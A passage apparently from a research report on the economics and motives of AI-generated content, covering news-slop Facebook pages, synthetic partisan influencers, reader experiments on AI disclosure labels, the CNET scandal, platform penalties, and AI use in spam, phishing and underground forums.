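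The operator also sold an online course on making money from Facebook. In the training videos, he said political subjects go viral fastest and showed pupils how to find a target audience and use ChatGPT to write about the news. He also said AI-generated short videos went viral up to ten times faster than other posts. This is a sales claim, but it shows what beginners were hearing. The course may have given him a steadier income than the pages, because he kept the fees whether or not his pupils succeeded.

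The largest of these operations is based mainly in Vietnam. In *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026) traced 340 Facebook pages that sent readers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe to invented news stories on websites with advertising. The pages had published 355,296 posts since 2025, an average of about two per page per day, which a person could manage for one page but not for 340. They published 3,919 posts on 4 May 2026 alone. The typical page had 11,000 followers, and the posts drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or about 270 each.

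Lavigne and colleagues checked 5,894 posts from the network's Canadian-news pages and found that 54% were false or unsupported. Most of these attached an invented quotation, statistic or dramatic scene to a real topic. The rate is higher than the 41% that Russell and colleagues found in AI-written newspaper articles, though the two teams used different methods. The falsehoods also differ in kind, because the newspapers' AI errors were probably accidental, while dramatic false quotations attract clicks.

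Advertisers, including public bodies in Canada, unknowingly paid for these stories. NewsGuard counted 141 commercial brands that had advertised on AI content farms within a two-month period.

High earnings are probably not typical. Reporters notice pages that succeed, and a student of the Sri Lankan course whose page reached 40 people would probably not appear in an investigation. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* shows how uneven the rewards can be. The network had 26 channels in English and Russian, including one with more than a million subscribers and another with thirteen. The channels used synthetic voices and AI-made pictures, and five also had an artificial newsreader.

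The two billion views in that title are a lifetime total of just over 1.8 billion, more than half of it from one channel. Some of the channels are much older than 2025, with the oldest dating from 2007, and DFRLab suspects that the operators converted them into content farms in 2025. Many of the views on older videos may therefore predate any use of AI. DFRLab saw advertisements on the videos but could not establish whether the operators received any of the money.

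Content farms with a public owner may behave differently from anonymous ones. Brown Brothers Media, which bought struggling news sites and filled them with AI articles, stopped publishing after the technology site Futurism investigated it, according to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026). The halt may be temporary, but the company did react to exposure, whereas the cost model assumed that content farms have no reputation to lose. A company with a registered name and business partners has more at stake than an anonymous operator, who can start again with a new page.

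### Partisan outlets from right and left

Partisan outlets are a useful test of whether political commitment speeds up AI adoption, because their owners want votes or influence as well as money. If it does, these outlets should have adopted AI sooner than apolitical sites with similar costs.

Pink slime networks complicate this test because by 2019 they were already publishing stories from templates, using software to insert figures such as house prices or school results into ready-made sentences. Once the template exists, each extra story takes almost no work, so a language model saves the network very little on these. It helps more with an attack on a candidate or a profile of a mayor, which can't be filled in from a table of data. The cost model would therefore predict that these networks adopted generative tools later for routine local stories than for political ones. No one seems to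 have tested this, and the date when Metric Media first used a language model is not publicly known.

There is also no study of AI adoption by political leaning. Media Bias/Fact Check, whose ratings Hanley and Durumeric used to classify news sites, rates political bias as well as reliability, so a researcher could easily run one detector on left-wing and right-wing sites of similar size. For now, the evidence consists of individual cases, mostly involving images and video.

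Most of the documented cases are on the right. Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*, reports that the Trump administration has posted AI-generated images and memes on official White House accounts. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025), an opinion essay without measurements, argues that a gap was opening between the parties, with Republicans ahead, and that one side would do most of the AI campaigning in 2026. *'Right-wing fantasy'* (2026), from the left-leaning site Raw Story, summarises an argument by Alice Marwick, who studies online media. She argues that image generators suit the right because they can instantly produce a picture to go with an inflammatory talking point. This could help explain a difference in images, but it wouldn't apply to written articles.

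The White House case fits poorly with the simplest form of the reputational explanation. The White House is one of the most prominent institutions, yet the administration uses AI openly and answered criticism by promising more memes. Its supporters apparently don't mind. How much an actor loses from exposure depends on what its own audience objects to, and a government department that publishes tax guidance has a different audience from a political communications team in the same government.

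The right has also produced a business that pairs paid actors with AI-written scripts. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, Semafor, 2026) describes these "ghost creators", who perform nearly identical scripts attacking Democrats and reach millions of viewers.

The clearest recent case on the left is a group of imitation local news sites. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that sites of unknown origin were targeting important US House races. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ten of the sites each promoted a single Democrat and belonged to a group of 37 that the security firm VisionHeight had identified. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate.

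It is not clear whether a language model wrote these stories. A freelancer could write 16 articles in a few weeks, and even at $100 each they would cost $1,600, a trivial sum in a competitive congressional race. AI matters more to how the stories reach readers. When NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races, ChatGPT cited the network's sites in 19 answers, about half of the total. The Beacon's code labelled its pages as news articles, which may have helped. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, according to Huo. A partisan who wants to mislead voters through a chatbot needs only a few plausible pages that the chatbot will cite, and does not need AI to write them.

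### Artificial influencers in American politics

AI-generated people were the most visible new form of partisan content in 2026. An Instagram account under the name Jessica Foster showed a blonde soldier with Donald Trump, fighter jets and the footballer Lionel Messi. It gained more than a million followers in four months with just over 50 photos and videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI* (2026). The Army has no record of her, and nobody has identified the account's operator. The account sent followers to a subscription page on OnlyFans, which removed it because its rules require real people, and then to one on Fanvue, a smaller competitor that allows AI models.

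A 22-year-old medical student in northern India who calls himself Sam ran a similar account as Emily Hart, supposedly a nurse from Buffalo who loved guns and ice fishing. In KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, he says he needed money for travel, protein powder and a possible move to the United States. Student jobs in India paid about a dollar an hour, or $100 a month for four hours' work a day. He made the pictures with Google's image generator and asked Gemini how to give her a personality. Nearly all of the first messages she received came from older men who supported Trump, so he made her a Trump supporter.

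Sam spent 30 to 60 minutes a day on posts. ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026), which draws on a report in WIRED, puts his earnings at a few thousand dollars a month. If that meant $3,000, he was earning $100 to $200 per hour of posting, though he also had to deal with subscribers' messages, some of which were answered by software. The gap between this income and a dollar an hour would have attracted him more than any plausible saving on writing costs. It may also explain why so many operators of these pages live in India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Vietnam, where income from British or American audiences buys more than it would in Britain or the United States.

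Sam did not share Emily's opinions and found her fans ridiculous. He also created a liberal character, a red-haired woman with a nose ring who drank coffee in Brooklyn. She was "a complete flop" because people recognised the images as AI and ignored them. Sam concluded that liberals were cleverer. One attempt can't establish that, and Ej Dickson, the WIRED reporter who found him, thought he had put less work into the liberal character. The attempt shows that he would have served either audience if it had paid.

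He told paying subscribers that Emily was AI-generated. Some replied that they had guessed and would keep supporting her because she supported Trump. An operator with customers like these has little to lose from being exposed, even when exposure is certain.

The New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated Trump supporters, according to its article *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026), reprinted in The Star. Researchers at Purdue University found another dozen accounts on several platforms, and an analyst at the security firm Alethea found nine on YouTube. Many of the TikTok accounts shared captions, faces and spelling mistakes, such as "presidont". One changed its avatar's appearance six times in 37 videos, perhaps to see which version viewers preferred. The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026) describes similar characters dressed in military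 uniform or as immigration agents, and reports that Trump posted a video in which one made unfounded corruption claims against California's governor, Gavin Newsom.

TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts, found no sign of a covert influence operation and concluded that they belonged to spammers seeking engagement. The company can see data that outsiders can't, such as login locations, but it also has an interest in attributing the accounts to spammers, because spam is less embarrassing than foreign interference. Experts the newspaper consulted thought the operators could be a hired content farm, a foreign campaign or something else.

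Zuhair Lakhani, co-founder of Doublespeed, a company that runs synthetic influencers for advertisers, estimated that each post costs $1 to $3 to generate. At that rate, 37 videos from each of the 304 accounts would cost between $11,000 and $34,000. A spammer might spend that much in the hope of a profit, and a political campaign or a foreign government could easily afford it, so the cost doesn't show who was behind the accounts.

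Neither the New York Times nor the researchers it consulted found a comparable left-leaning network. This is the best available evidence that the two sides differ, but nobody searched systematically for accounts on both sides. The Times was tracking pro-Trump posts from the start, so it would have been less likely to find similar accounts with a different message.

### Belief or income

Two kinds of evidence help to show whether people publish out of belief or for income. Those who publish out of belief should stay on one political side even when the other pays better, and should keep publishing when there is no money in it.

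| Operation | Political consistency | Known income |
|---|---|---|
| Britain Today, Pakistan | Attacked the operator's own religion | About $1,500 a month, by his account |
| Facebook pages, Sri Lanka | Mostly anti-migrant, some posts in favour of immigration | Course fees, amount unknown |
| 340 Facebook pages, mainly Vietnam | Same story template for rival politicians | Advertising, amount unknown |
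| 26 YouTube war channels | Moved from one conflict to another together | Unconfirmed |
| Emily Hart, India | Operator tried both sides | A few thousand dollars a month |
| Daily Standart, Bulgaria | Always pro-Kremlin | Under $2 in January 2026, estimated |
| 37 local news sites, United States | Mostly pro-Democratic | None known |

Income explains the behaviour better in the first five. The Vietnamese network is perhaps the plainest example. Its operators reused one fabricated story with different politicians' names, including politicians from opposing parties, which would make no sense if they cared which party won. The YouTube channels covered Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer of 2025, then Ukraine and later Iran. DFRLab interprets this as a test of which conflict attracts the most viewers.

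Daily Standart is the strongest case against income as the motive. DFRLab's *Coordinated Bulgarian Facebook network amplifies fabricated for-profit political content* describes a website that invents statements by Vladimir Putin, illustrates them with AI-generated images and spreads them through nine Facebook groups with 211,600 members. The largest group is called "Support for Putin against the US". The site carries advertising and DFRLab calls the operation for-profit, but it also found that the content always kept to pro-Kremlin themes. The site had 1,165 visits in January 2026, which should have earned it less than $2. Its advertising company normally requires 3,000 visitors a day, so either the measured traffic is wrong or the operators found a way around the requirement. If the traffic figure is right, money can't be why they continue, and belief or a hidden sponsor becomes more likely.

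Daily Standart's use of AI is less clear than its politics. It published identical articles up to thirteen times under different web addresses and posted batches at exact ten-minute intervals. This suggests automated publishing, which doesn't require generative AI, and DFRLab's evidence of generative AI concerns the pictures. So the most ideological of the foreign operations may also have the least AI-written text.

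Self-reports make the income explanation look somewhat stronger than it is. An operator whom reporters have just caught spreading hatred has reason to say they needed the money, and a student who hopes to emigrate to the United States is unlikely to admit to political motives. Operators who act from conviction are also less likely to sell courses or appear on podcasts. But the template reused for rival politicians and the changes of subject also support the income explanation, and they don't depend on what operators say about themselves.

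The timing also suggests that income was the motive. People with strong political views could generate text cheaply with ChatGPT from the end of 2022, yet the Sri Lankan operators created or converted most of their pages between April and September 2025, and the YouTube network has been active since that summer. In October 2024, Meta had introduced the payment programme that the Sri Lankan course taught, and by 2025 AI pictures and video had become easy to make and fairly convincing. Investigators mostly study pages that are active when they look, so they may have missed earlier networks that closed.

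Operators paid by the view choose subjects their viewers respond to, so their content mostly reflects the audience's beliefs rather than their own. In several of these cases the subject was immigration or support for Trump. A large amount of right-wing AI content may therefore be weak evidence of how quickly right-wing activists adopted the tools. Content made for money can still have the same political effect as content made by activists. NewsGuard reported that a content farm called CitizenWatchReport published a false claim that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine, and that Russian state media then spread it.

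Contractors bring the two motives together. Lakhani told the New York Times that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had approached Doublespeed. He said the company had refused them on moral grounds, but that many others accept such contracts, which are larger and "very tempting". The client may be a committed partisan who has never used an image generator. The contractor chooses the tools, probably on cost, and may already have been using them to market products such as vitamins.

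## What being caught costs: experiments, scandals and platform penalties

Few newspapers that print AI text tell their readers, and one possible reason is fear of how readers will react. Researchers have measured that reaction by giving people the same text with and without an AI label.

### What a label does

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 4,976 people in the United States and Britain headlines that looked like Facebook posts, some written by ChatGPT and the rest by people. In the first of two experiments, labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, while labeling it as false lowered them by 9.33 points. The AI label lowered ratings by similar amounts for true and false headlines, and it also lowered them for headlines that people had written.

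In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants what the label meant. The penalty was no longer significant when they said that a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it, or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. It remained when they said that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. It was about as large when they explained nothing, so readers apparently assume that nobody supervised the AI. The headlines carried no outlet's name, so the experiment shows how a label affects readers' view of a claim, but not their view of the newspaper that publishes it.

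*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024 rather than paid volunteers, who may differ from the general public. Everyone read an article about universal basic income that resembled a BBC News page, and half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy, but it didn't change support for it or concern about misinformation.

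The penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short, neutral passage about generative AI. The published averages imply a drop of about 0.24 points without the passage and 0.08 with it. If familiarity has the same effect outside the experiment, the penalty has probably shrunk since 2024.

Newspapers' own readers seem harsher, at least those who answer surveys. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland that put AI notices on real stories. Of the readers who responded, 42% said the notice made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said more likely. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to respond. In controlled tests on a broader American sample, notices that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents lowered trust slightly. The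 drops for AI-drafted stories and AI summaries were not statistically significant, and a notice about translation made almost no difference.

### What readers do

Poor ratings cost a publisher money only if readers also leave. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people whether they would subscribe to a fictional news outlet after reading four of its articles. Half said yes when the articles had no AI notice. They said yes in 14 of 32 sessions with a one-line notice and in 10 of 36 with a detailed paragraph. Everyone read the articles without a notice first, so tiredness or boredom may explain part of the decline.

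Trusting News found nearly the opposite in its tests. Confidence in the outlet rose as the notice gave more detail, but it was highest for stories with no notice or with a notice saying no AI was used. The groups of 16 and 18 people in the subscription study are too small to outweigh that result.

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment with a real outlet, reported in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*. They gave 2,870 British adults an article from The Conversation, a site where academics write about the news, and offered them its weekly newsletter. The article carried either the original agency photograph or a closely matched AI image, with or without a line giving the image's source. Sign-up rates ranged from 36.5% to 39.3% across the four groups, and the differences were not statistically significant.

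Most participants could not tell the images apart. Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% thought AI had made it, compared with 45.8% of those who saw the unlabelled AI image. People who thought they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, whichever image they had actually seen.

Adena and colleagues also report that AI images raised sign-ups by about 10 points among people who misjudged the image. This comparison is misleading because people who misjudged the AI image thought it was real, while people who misjudged the photograph thought it was fake. It therefore compares two beliefs rather than two images. The researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, and people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its picture.

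Even if believing an image was AI caused the whole 10-point gap in sign-ups, labelling one image would reduce an outlet's sign-ups by only about 0.9 points. With the label, 51.6% of participants believed the image was AI, compared with 42.9% for the credited photograph, and 10% of that 8.7-point difference is about 0.9 points. An unlabelled AI image would not reduce sign-ups on average, and an outlet that used only real photographs would still lose some because almost half its readers would suspect the images were AI.

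### Use, disclosure or errors

Penalties are larger when people judge a person instead of a text. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on how disclosing AI use affects trust. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*).

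Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed it, did not remove the drop in trust. Altay and Gilardi found that a similar explanation did remove it for headlines, perhaps because people expect more personal effort and judgement from a professor or designer. In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann traced the loss of trust to a sense that the person was behaving unusually, was less committed to the job and was less authentic. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae with a similar result. Readers who believed an author had used AI rated the text's quality the same but thought the author less qualified.

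People penalise both AI use itself and those who admit it. But *The transparency dilemma*, the paper on the 13 experiments, reports that trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use. If disclosure brings a certain loss of d, and exposure brings a loss of e with probability q, a publisher loses less on average by staying silent whenever q is below d/e. With a d of 16% and an invented e of 24%, silence is the better choice unless the chance of being found out exceeds two in three. This calculation predicts a low rate of disclosure, and the rate at American newspapers is low.

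Disclosure can also help where readers are already suspicious. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites an experiment on research abstracts in which readers who saw no disclosure speculated about who had written the text. Disclosure ended the speculation and raised trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that penalties appear mainly where people think some of the content is AI-written and some is not, as on Amazon, where reviewers accuse authors of using AI although the books carry no AI label. In advertising, disclosure has had both positive and negative effects, according to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026).

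None of these experiments shows how readers react when an AI article turns out to be wrong. The closest evidence comes from Altay and Gilardi, whose "false" label lowered a headline's ratings 3.5 times as much as their AI label did. A real scandal usually combines errors with concealment, as happened at the technology site CNET.

### CNET and two later cases

CNET was an established publisher with a newsroom, yet it was among the first to use a language model to write whole articles. By November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, it was publishing personal finance explainers written by a tool that its owner, Red Ventures, had built. The byline was "CNET Money Staff", and PBS reported that readers had to click on the byline to learn about the software.

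In January 2023 Futurism revealed that CNET was publishing AI-written articles, and then found errors in them. According to The Desk, one article said that a saver who deposited $10,000 would earn $10,300 in a year, when the saver would have earned only $300. CNET had told readers that its editors strictly reviewed the articles, but when it checked all 77 of them, it corrected 41. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that some of the corrections replaced phrases that were "not entirely original". Either the plagiarism checker had missed them or an editor had not used it properly. *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories* (Roush, 2023) notes that "What Is Compound Interest?" was one of the corrected articles.

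The Shortcut's *CNET used AI to write articles for a year and a half* dates the practice to well before November 2022. It reports that Connie Guglielmo, CNET's editor, insisted to her staff that the project had been quiet rather than secret. Guglielmo objected that reporters were confusing the AI writer with an older tool that inserted numbers into stories about interest rates and share prices. A site's place in the adoption order can therefore depend on whether such a tool counts as AI.

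CNET is a counterexample to the reputational explanation, because a site with a name to protect should have waited. The way it made money fits the cost explanation better. A commentary from the National University of Singapore attributes the project to Red Ventures' wish for more search-optimised articles carrying advertising. CNET's finance pages earned money much as a content farm does, but under a respected newsroom's name. Few people at CNET outside a small team knew much about the tool. Staff often could not tell which stories it had written, so those who worried about the site's reputation may have had little say.

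CNET probably saved very little. The hypothetical local paper in the cost model saved $60 per article. At that rate, CNET would have saved $4,620 on its 77 articles, and reviewing them all again must have used up much of that.

The consequences of the scandal are harder to measure. CNET stopped using the tool, Thorbecke reported for CNN in *Plagued with errors*. Within about two months it had laid off some 10% of its staff, according to *CNET Lays Off Staff After AI-Generated Articles Cause Errors and Plagiarism Scandal* (2023), an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents. The title suggests a link between the scandal and the layoffs, but the entry's summary is AI-generated, and the order of events doesn't show that one caused the other. CNET's traffic and advertising income before and after January 2023 would be better evidence, but no figures seem to be public.

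Concealment was the main complaint in a later case. That November, Bauder (2023) reported in *Sports Illustrated is accused of publishing articles written by AI* that the magazine was accused of crediting AI-written articles to reporters who did not exist. An invented author is worse than a vague byline because nobody can defend it as a misunderstanding.

Business Insider's editor-in-chief has since told staff in a memo that they could draft stories with AI, possibly without telling readers, according to UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*. The memo soon became public. Discovering that an article was drafted with AI should harm the outlet less when readers already know the policy, though an error could still do serious damage.

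### Penalties from platforms

Search engines and advertising companies can also penalize a publisher. Google introduced its rule against scaled content abuse in March 2024, and a site that breaks it may fall in the search results or disappear from them. That April, Google announced that its ranking changes and earlier efforts had left 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content in its results. This is Google's own figure, and it doesn't measure what the affected sites lost. In Graphite's data, the AI share of new articles kept rising over the year in which the rule took effect.

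Advertising companies can refuse to work with a site, which may be one reason He and Govindan found that AI-dominated sites rarely used the networks that accept only high-quality publishers. Exclusion from those networks probably lowers a site's income without ending it, since many of these sites can still use AdSense. NewsGuard also found ads from 141 brands on AI content farms, which suggests that exclusion works poorly.

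Video platforms can stop paying channels. In July 2025 YouTube clarified its payment rules to exclude mass-produced videos. The network of war channels that DFRLab investigated became active that summer. If its operators received no advertising money, the rule may have worked in a way that outsiders can't see.

Even an effective penalty may only make an operator replace its sites more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new site costs $100 to set up and earns $50 a month until a platform removes it. If platforms remove a share r of sites each month, the average site lasts 1/r months and earns 50/r dollars. Platforms would have to remove at least half of the sites every month to eliminate the operator's profit. At 10% a month, the average site would last ten months and make a profit of $400.

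A newspaper removed from search results can't just move to a new site, as a content farm can, because the new site would not have the newspaper's name, archive or subscribers. The same penalty therefore deters a newspaper far more than a content farm, and Google's rule may most discourage the publishers that were already the most cautious.

Penalties should work better when they fall on something the operator can't easily replace, such as a payment account. If Google closed the AdSense account shared by the 18 recipe and lifestyle sites, all 18 would lose that income at once. Indian fact-checkers described a similar effect to Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), who interviewed them for *Generative Propaganda*, a different paper from the DC Weekly study of the same name. The fact-checkers said people made fewer voice clones with ElevenLabs, a speech generator, after the company introduced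 a fee. The fee was only $1 a month, but paying it tied users to accounts that could identify them.

### Reputable institutions that adopted early

Companies and international bodies have reputations to protect, yet many of them took up AI writing quickly. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) measured its spread in press releases, job postings and complaints to an American financial regulator. The method estimates the share of AI writing across each month's texts, not whether any single document used it. It treats the texts as a blend of two patterns of word use, one from human writing before ChatGPT and one from model-written versions of similar texts, and finds the proportions that best fit the words observed. To create the model-written versions, the researchers had a language model summarize real texts and then expand the summaries.

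The table adds the share for American newspapers that Russell and colleagues found. It also includes an estimate for job postings at firms of all sizes from *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

| Text | Estimated AI share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate press releases | Up to 24% | Late 2024 |
| Consumer complaints | About 18% | Late 2024 |
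| United Nations press releases | Nearly 14% | Late 2024 |
| Job postings, small firms | Just under 10% | Late 2024 |
| Job postings, all firms | About 3% | After ChatGPT's release |
| American newspaper articles | 9.1% | Summer 2025 |

Corporate press releases were well ahead of newspapers in using AI, although a listed company can lose billions of dollars if its reputation suffers and a county weekly has very little to lose. The gap is probably larger than it looks, because the newspaper figure counts articles with any AI text, while the other figures estimate the share of text that a model wrote or altered.

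Surveys of firms also contradict the idea that those with the most to lose adopt last. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that about 41% of companies with at least 250 employees used some form of AI in 2024, compared with about 11% of those with 10 to 49. Large firms have more money and technical staff. But Eurostat counts any AI, including software that forecasts demand or inspects products, and customers never see most of that. In the job postings, which outsiders do see, small firms are ahead. Large firms may be more cautious, or very small firms may have nobody whose job is to write advertisements.

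This rules out the simple version of the reputational explanation, in which an actor's fame or size determines how cautious it is. The common fix of limiting the explanation to text that the public reads and that doesn't disclose AI use isn't enough, because most press releases fit that description and companies adopted AI for them early.

The experiments suggest that readers penalise AI use most when they expect someone's own judgement or effort, as they do from a professor, a designer or a newspaper columnist. Hardly anyone reads a press release for its author's voice, and a company can be held to what the release says whoever drafted it. For the same reasons, a UN country office risks little by using a chatbot to polish its English.

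If an explanation is narrowed after each result that contradicts it, no result can disprove it. A fair test would fix the categories in advance. Researchers could, for example, compare a university's press releases with the signed essays on its website, after checking that staff with similar pay write both. If the essays contained as much AI text as the releases, the narrower explanation would be wrong too.

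### Why Indian creators avoided deepfakes

Daepp and colleagues offer more direct evidence, because they asked people what had held them back, in 72 interviews around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. The 35 interviewees in Taiwan were mostly people who track or counter disinformation, such as fact-checkers and officials. The 37 in India also included influencers, political consultants and advertisers who make content, so the creators' accounts come only from India.

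The interviewees saw few deceptive deepfakes, though many experts had predicted a flood of them before the elections. The creators mentioned the law and their reputations more than the quality or cost of the tools. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI start-up, stopped making deepfakes after a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national outcry. He later pledged transparency with other technologists and put a visible watermark on his work. Balram Vishwakarma, who built a marketing firm on the success of an Instagram page, said the industry was small and clients would drop him if they caught him doing something shady.

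Many creators made their use of AI obvious instead, which lowered the risk of a defamation case or a scandal. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav gave an image of a candidate a cartoonish look so that nobody would mistake it for a photograph. He thought it worked just as well because viewers who agreed with its message did not care whether it was real.

These accounts support the reputational explanation, with some reservations. The creators spoke to researchers, many under their own names, so they had reputations to protect. Anyone who had made a deceptive deepfake would have had good reason to deny it. Fear of lost business is also hard to separate from fear of arrest, which had happened to one influencer.

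Their caution did not extend to text. An influencer described using ChatGPT to vary the captions in a paid campaign to make a hashtag trend, because fact-checkers would notice if every account posted the same words. Readers did not know that AI was involved or that someone had paid for the posts. The creators' restraint seems to depend on how easily people could trace a deception to them, and a caption on another person's account is much harder to trace than a video on their own.

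Troll groups and content farms have even less to fear. In Taiwan, sharing a deepfake of an election candidate can lead to prison, but the law is hard to enforce against operators abroad. An anonymous account's history can still lower its value to buyers. One interviewee had paid an operation to post comments supporting her, then discovered that the same accounts had earlier posted for the party she opposed. The seller could have hidden this by deleting the old posts first.

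## Spammers, criminals and state propagandists

Bulk spammers adopted generative AI quickly, but no faster than ordinary web publishers. Fraudsters who choose their victims one at a time were much slower. DC Weekly, the one state-backed site whose switch to AI has an exact date, switched months after the first AI content farms appeared. Spammers, fraudsters and covert propagandists have little reputation to protect, so they should have adopted generative AI first and used it for everything if fear of exposure were the main thing keeping people from it.

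### Spam and targeted fraud

The main figures on email come from Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago analysed spam and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025, using data from Barracuda, which sells email security. They measured their detectors' false alarms on the emails sent before ChatGPT's release. By April 2025, AI was writing 51% of the spam and 14% of the emails used in business email compromise, a fraud in which the attacker typically asks a senior employee, such as a chief financial officer, to transfer money. These figures come from the most precise of three detectors, so the real shares are probably somewhat higher.

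According to Greenberg, in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*, AI's share of spam climbed steadily until early 2024, jumped that March and has fluctuated since July 2024. Its share of business email compromise rose slowly throughout. A few large senders could cause a jump like the one in spam, because one campaign can fill a sample with versions of the same message.

Graphite's estimate of the AI-generated share of new English articles was also close to 50% in early 2025. Spammers were not ahead of publishers such as recipe blogs in using AI, even though they have much less to lose.

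The cost model helps to explain why. A spammer sends one text to a huge number of people, so writing costs almost nothing per email. If a text costs $10 and goes to a million addresses, getting it free would save a thousandth of a cent per email. AI saves much more when the spammer wants many versions of a message, to get past filters that recognise repeated wording. A thousand versions written by hand at $10 each would cost $10,000. GPT-4 could write them all for $24 at its old price, assuming 400 tokens each.

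Barracuda's data fit this account. Some of the AI-written spam reworded a single message, and attackers seemed to be testing which versions got through and drew clicks. The AI emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human ones, but were no more urgent in tone. The study's lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mostly improving their emails and had not changed their strategies.

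A fraudster who impersonates a chief executive saves a few dollars at most by having a chatbot write the email. Most of the work is finding out who approves payments, and one odd phrase can alert the victim. Detectors struggle with very short emails, so they may miss some AI use in this kind of fraud.

Early chatbots were also worse than skilled people at writing such emails. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers sent phishing emails to 112 volunteers. Between 30% and 44% clicked the link in emails that GPT had written, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that followed the V-Triad, a set of expert rules for writing deceptive messages. For generic phishing emails, the rate was 19% to 28%.

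Automatic personalisation has since become cheap and effective. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 people in which software searched the web for information about each recipient, and a language model used it to write them an email. These emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, at minimal extra cost.

Most fraudsters did not seem to be using language models to personalise phishing emails, judging by the emails that researchers have examined. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) draws on 6,000 emails reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Among the emails aimed at particular people, 8.6% were personalised, compared with over 90% of those that a language model wrote for the researchers using social media data. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because people report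 the phishing emails they recognise, and the most convincing ones may never reach the group.

Fraudsters may have caught up since. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) gives figures from Hoxhunt, a company that runs phishing simulations. AI wrote less than 5% of the phishing Hoxhunt observed for most of 2025, but there was a 14-fold increase late in the year. If the share started at 4%, it would have reached 56%. A rise this sudden could again come from a few large campaigns, or from a change in how the company detects AI.

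More AI-written email has not clearly meant more phishing. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Drives Doubling of Phishing Attacks in a Year* reports that filters caught one phishing email every 19 seconds in 2025, up from one every 42 seconds in 2024. The figures come from Cofense, a security company that attributes the rise to AI. But APWG counted 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, almost the same as the 3.76 million in 2024. Both sets of figures could be right, because APWG counts phishing websites rather than emails, but Cofense profits from alarm about phishing. In June 2026 APWG counted 425,808 attacks, its highest monthly total since April 2023, when it counted 597,789. That peak came five months after ChatGPT's release, when AI was writing much less of the spam.

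Scam text messages are even harder to interpret. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) records a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to draw a reply, which fits the timing of ChatGPT's release. But the researchers could not tell AI-written messages from human ones, and phishing kits, which let unskilled people set up scam sites and messages cheaply, were becoming easier to get at the same time.

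### Underground forums

Criminals trade tools and advice on underground forums, so their posts can show which uses of AI they try and whether they think these work. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) reach sceptical conclusions in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, the largest study of the forums. They searched a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts and found 97,895 threads related to AI that began between November 2022 and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these closely and later extended the data to July 2026.

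Most of the successful uses were in businesses that already relied on automation and earned little per item, such as search spam, social media bots and romance scams. Members filled blogs with generated articles and sold e-books written mostly by ChatGPT, often earning only a few hundred dollars a week. One member recommended copying a directory of local doctors and having a model turn the data into sentences, to produce hundreds of pages that Google was less likely to reject as thin content. Even these methods took a lot of manual editing.

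Threads about automating articles peaked soon after ChatGPT's release and then declined. Hughes and colleagues suggest that people stopped asking for help because the methods worked. Falling income is another possible reason. From 2024, members complained that chatbots and Google's AI summaries were taking away their visitors, and some responded by publishing even more pages.

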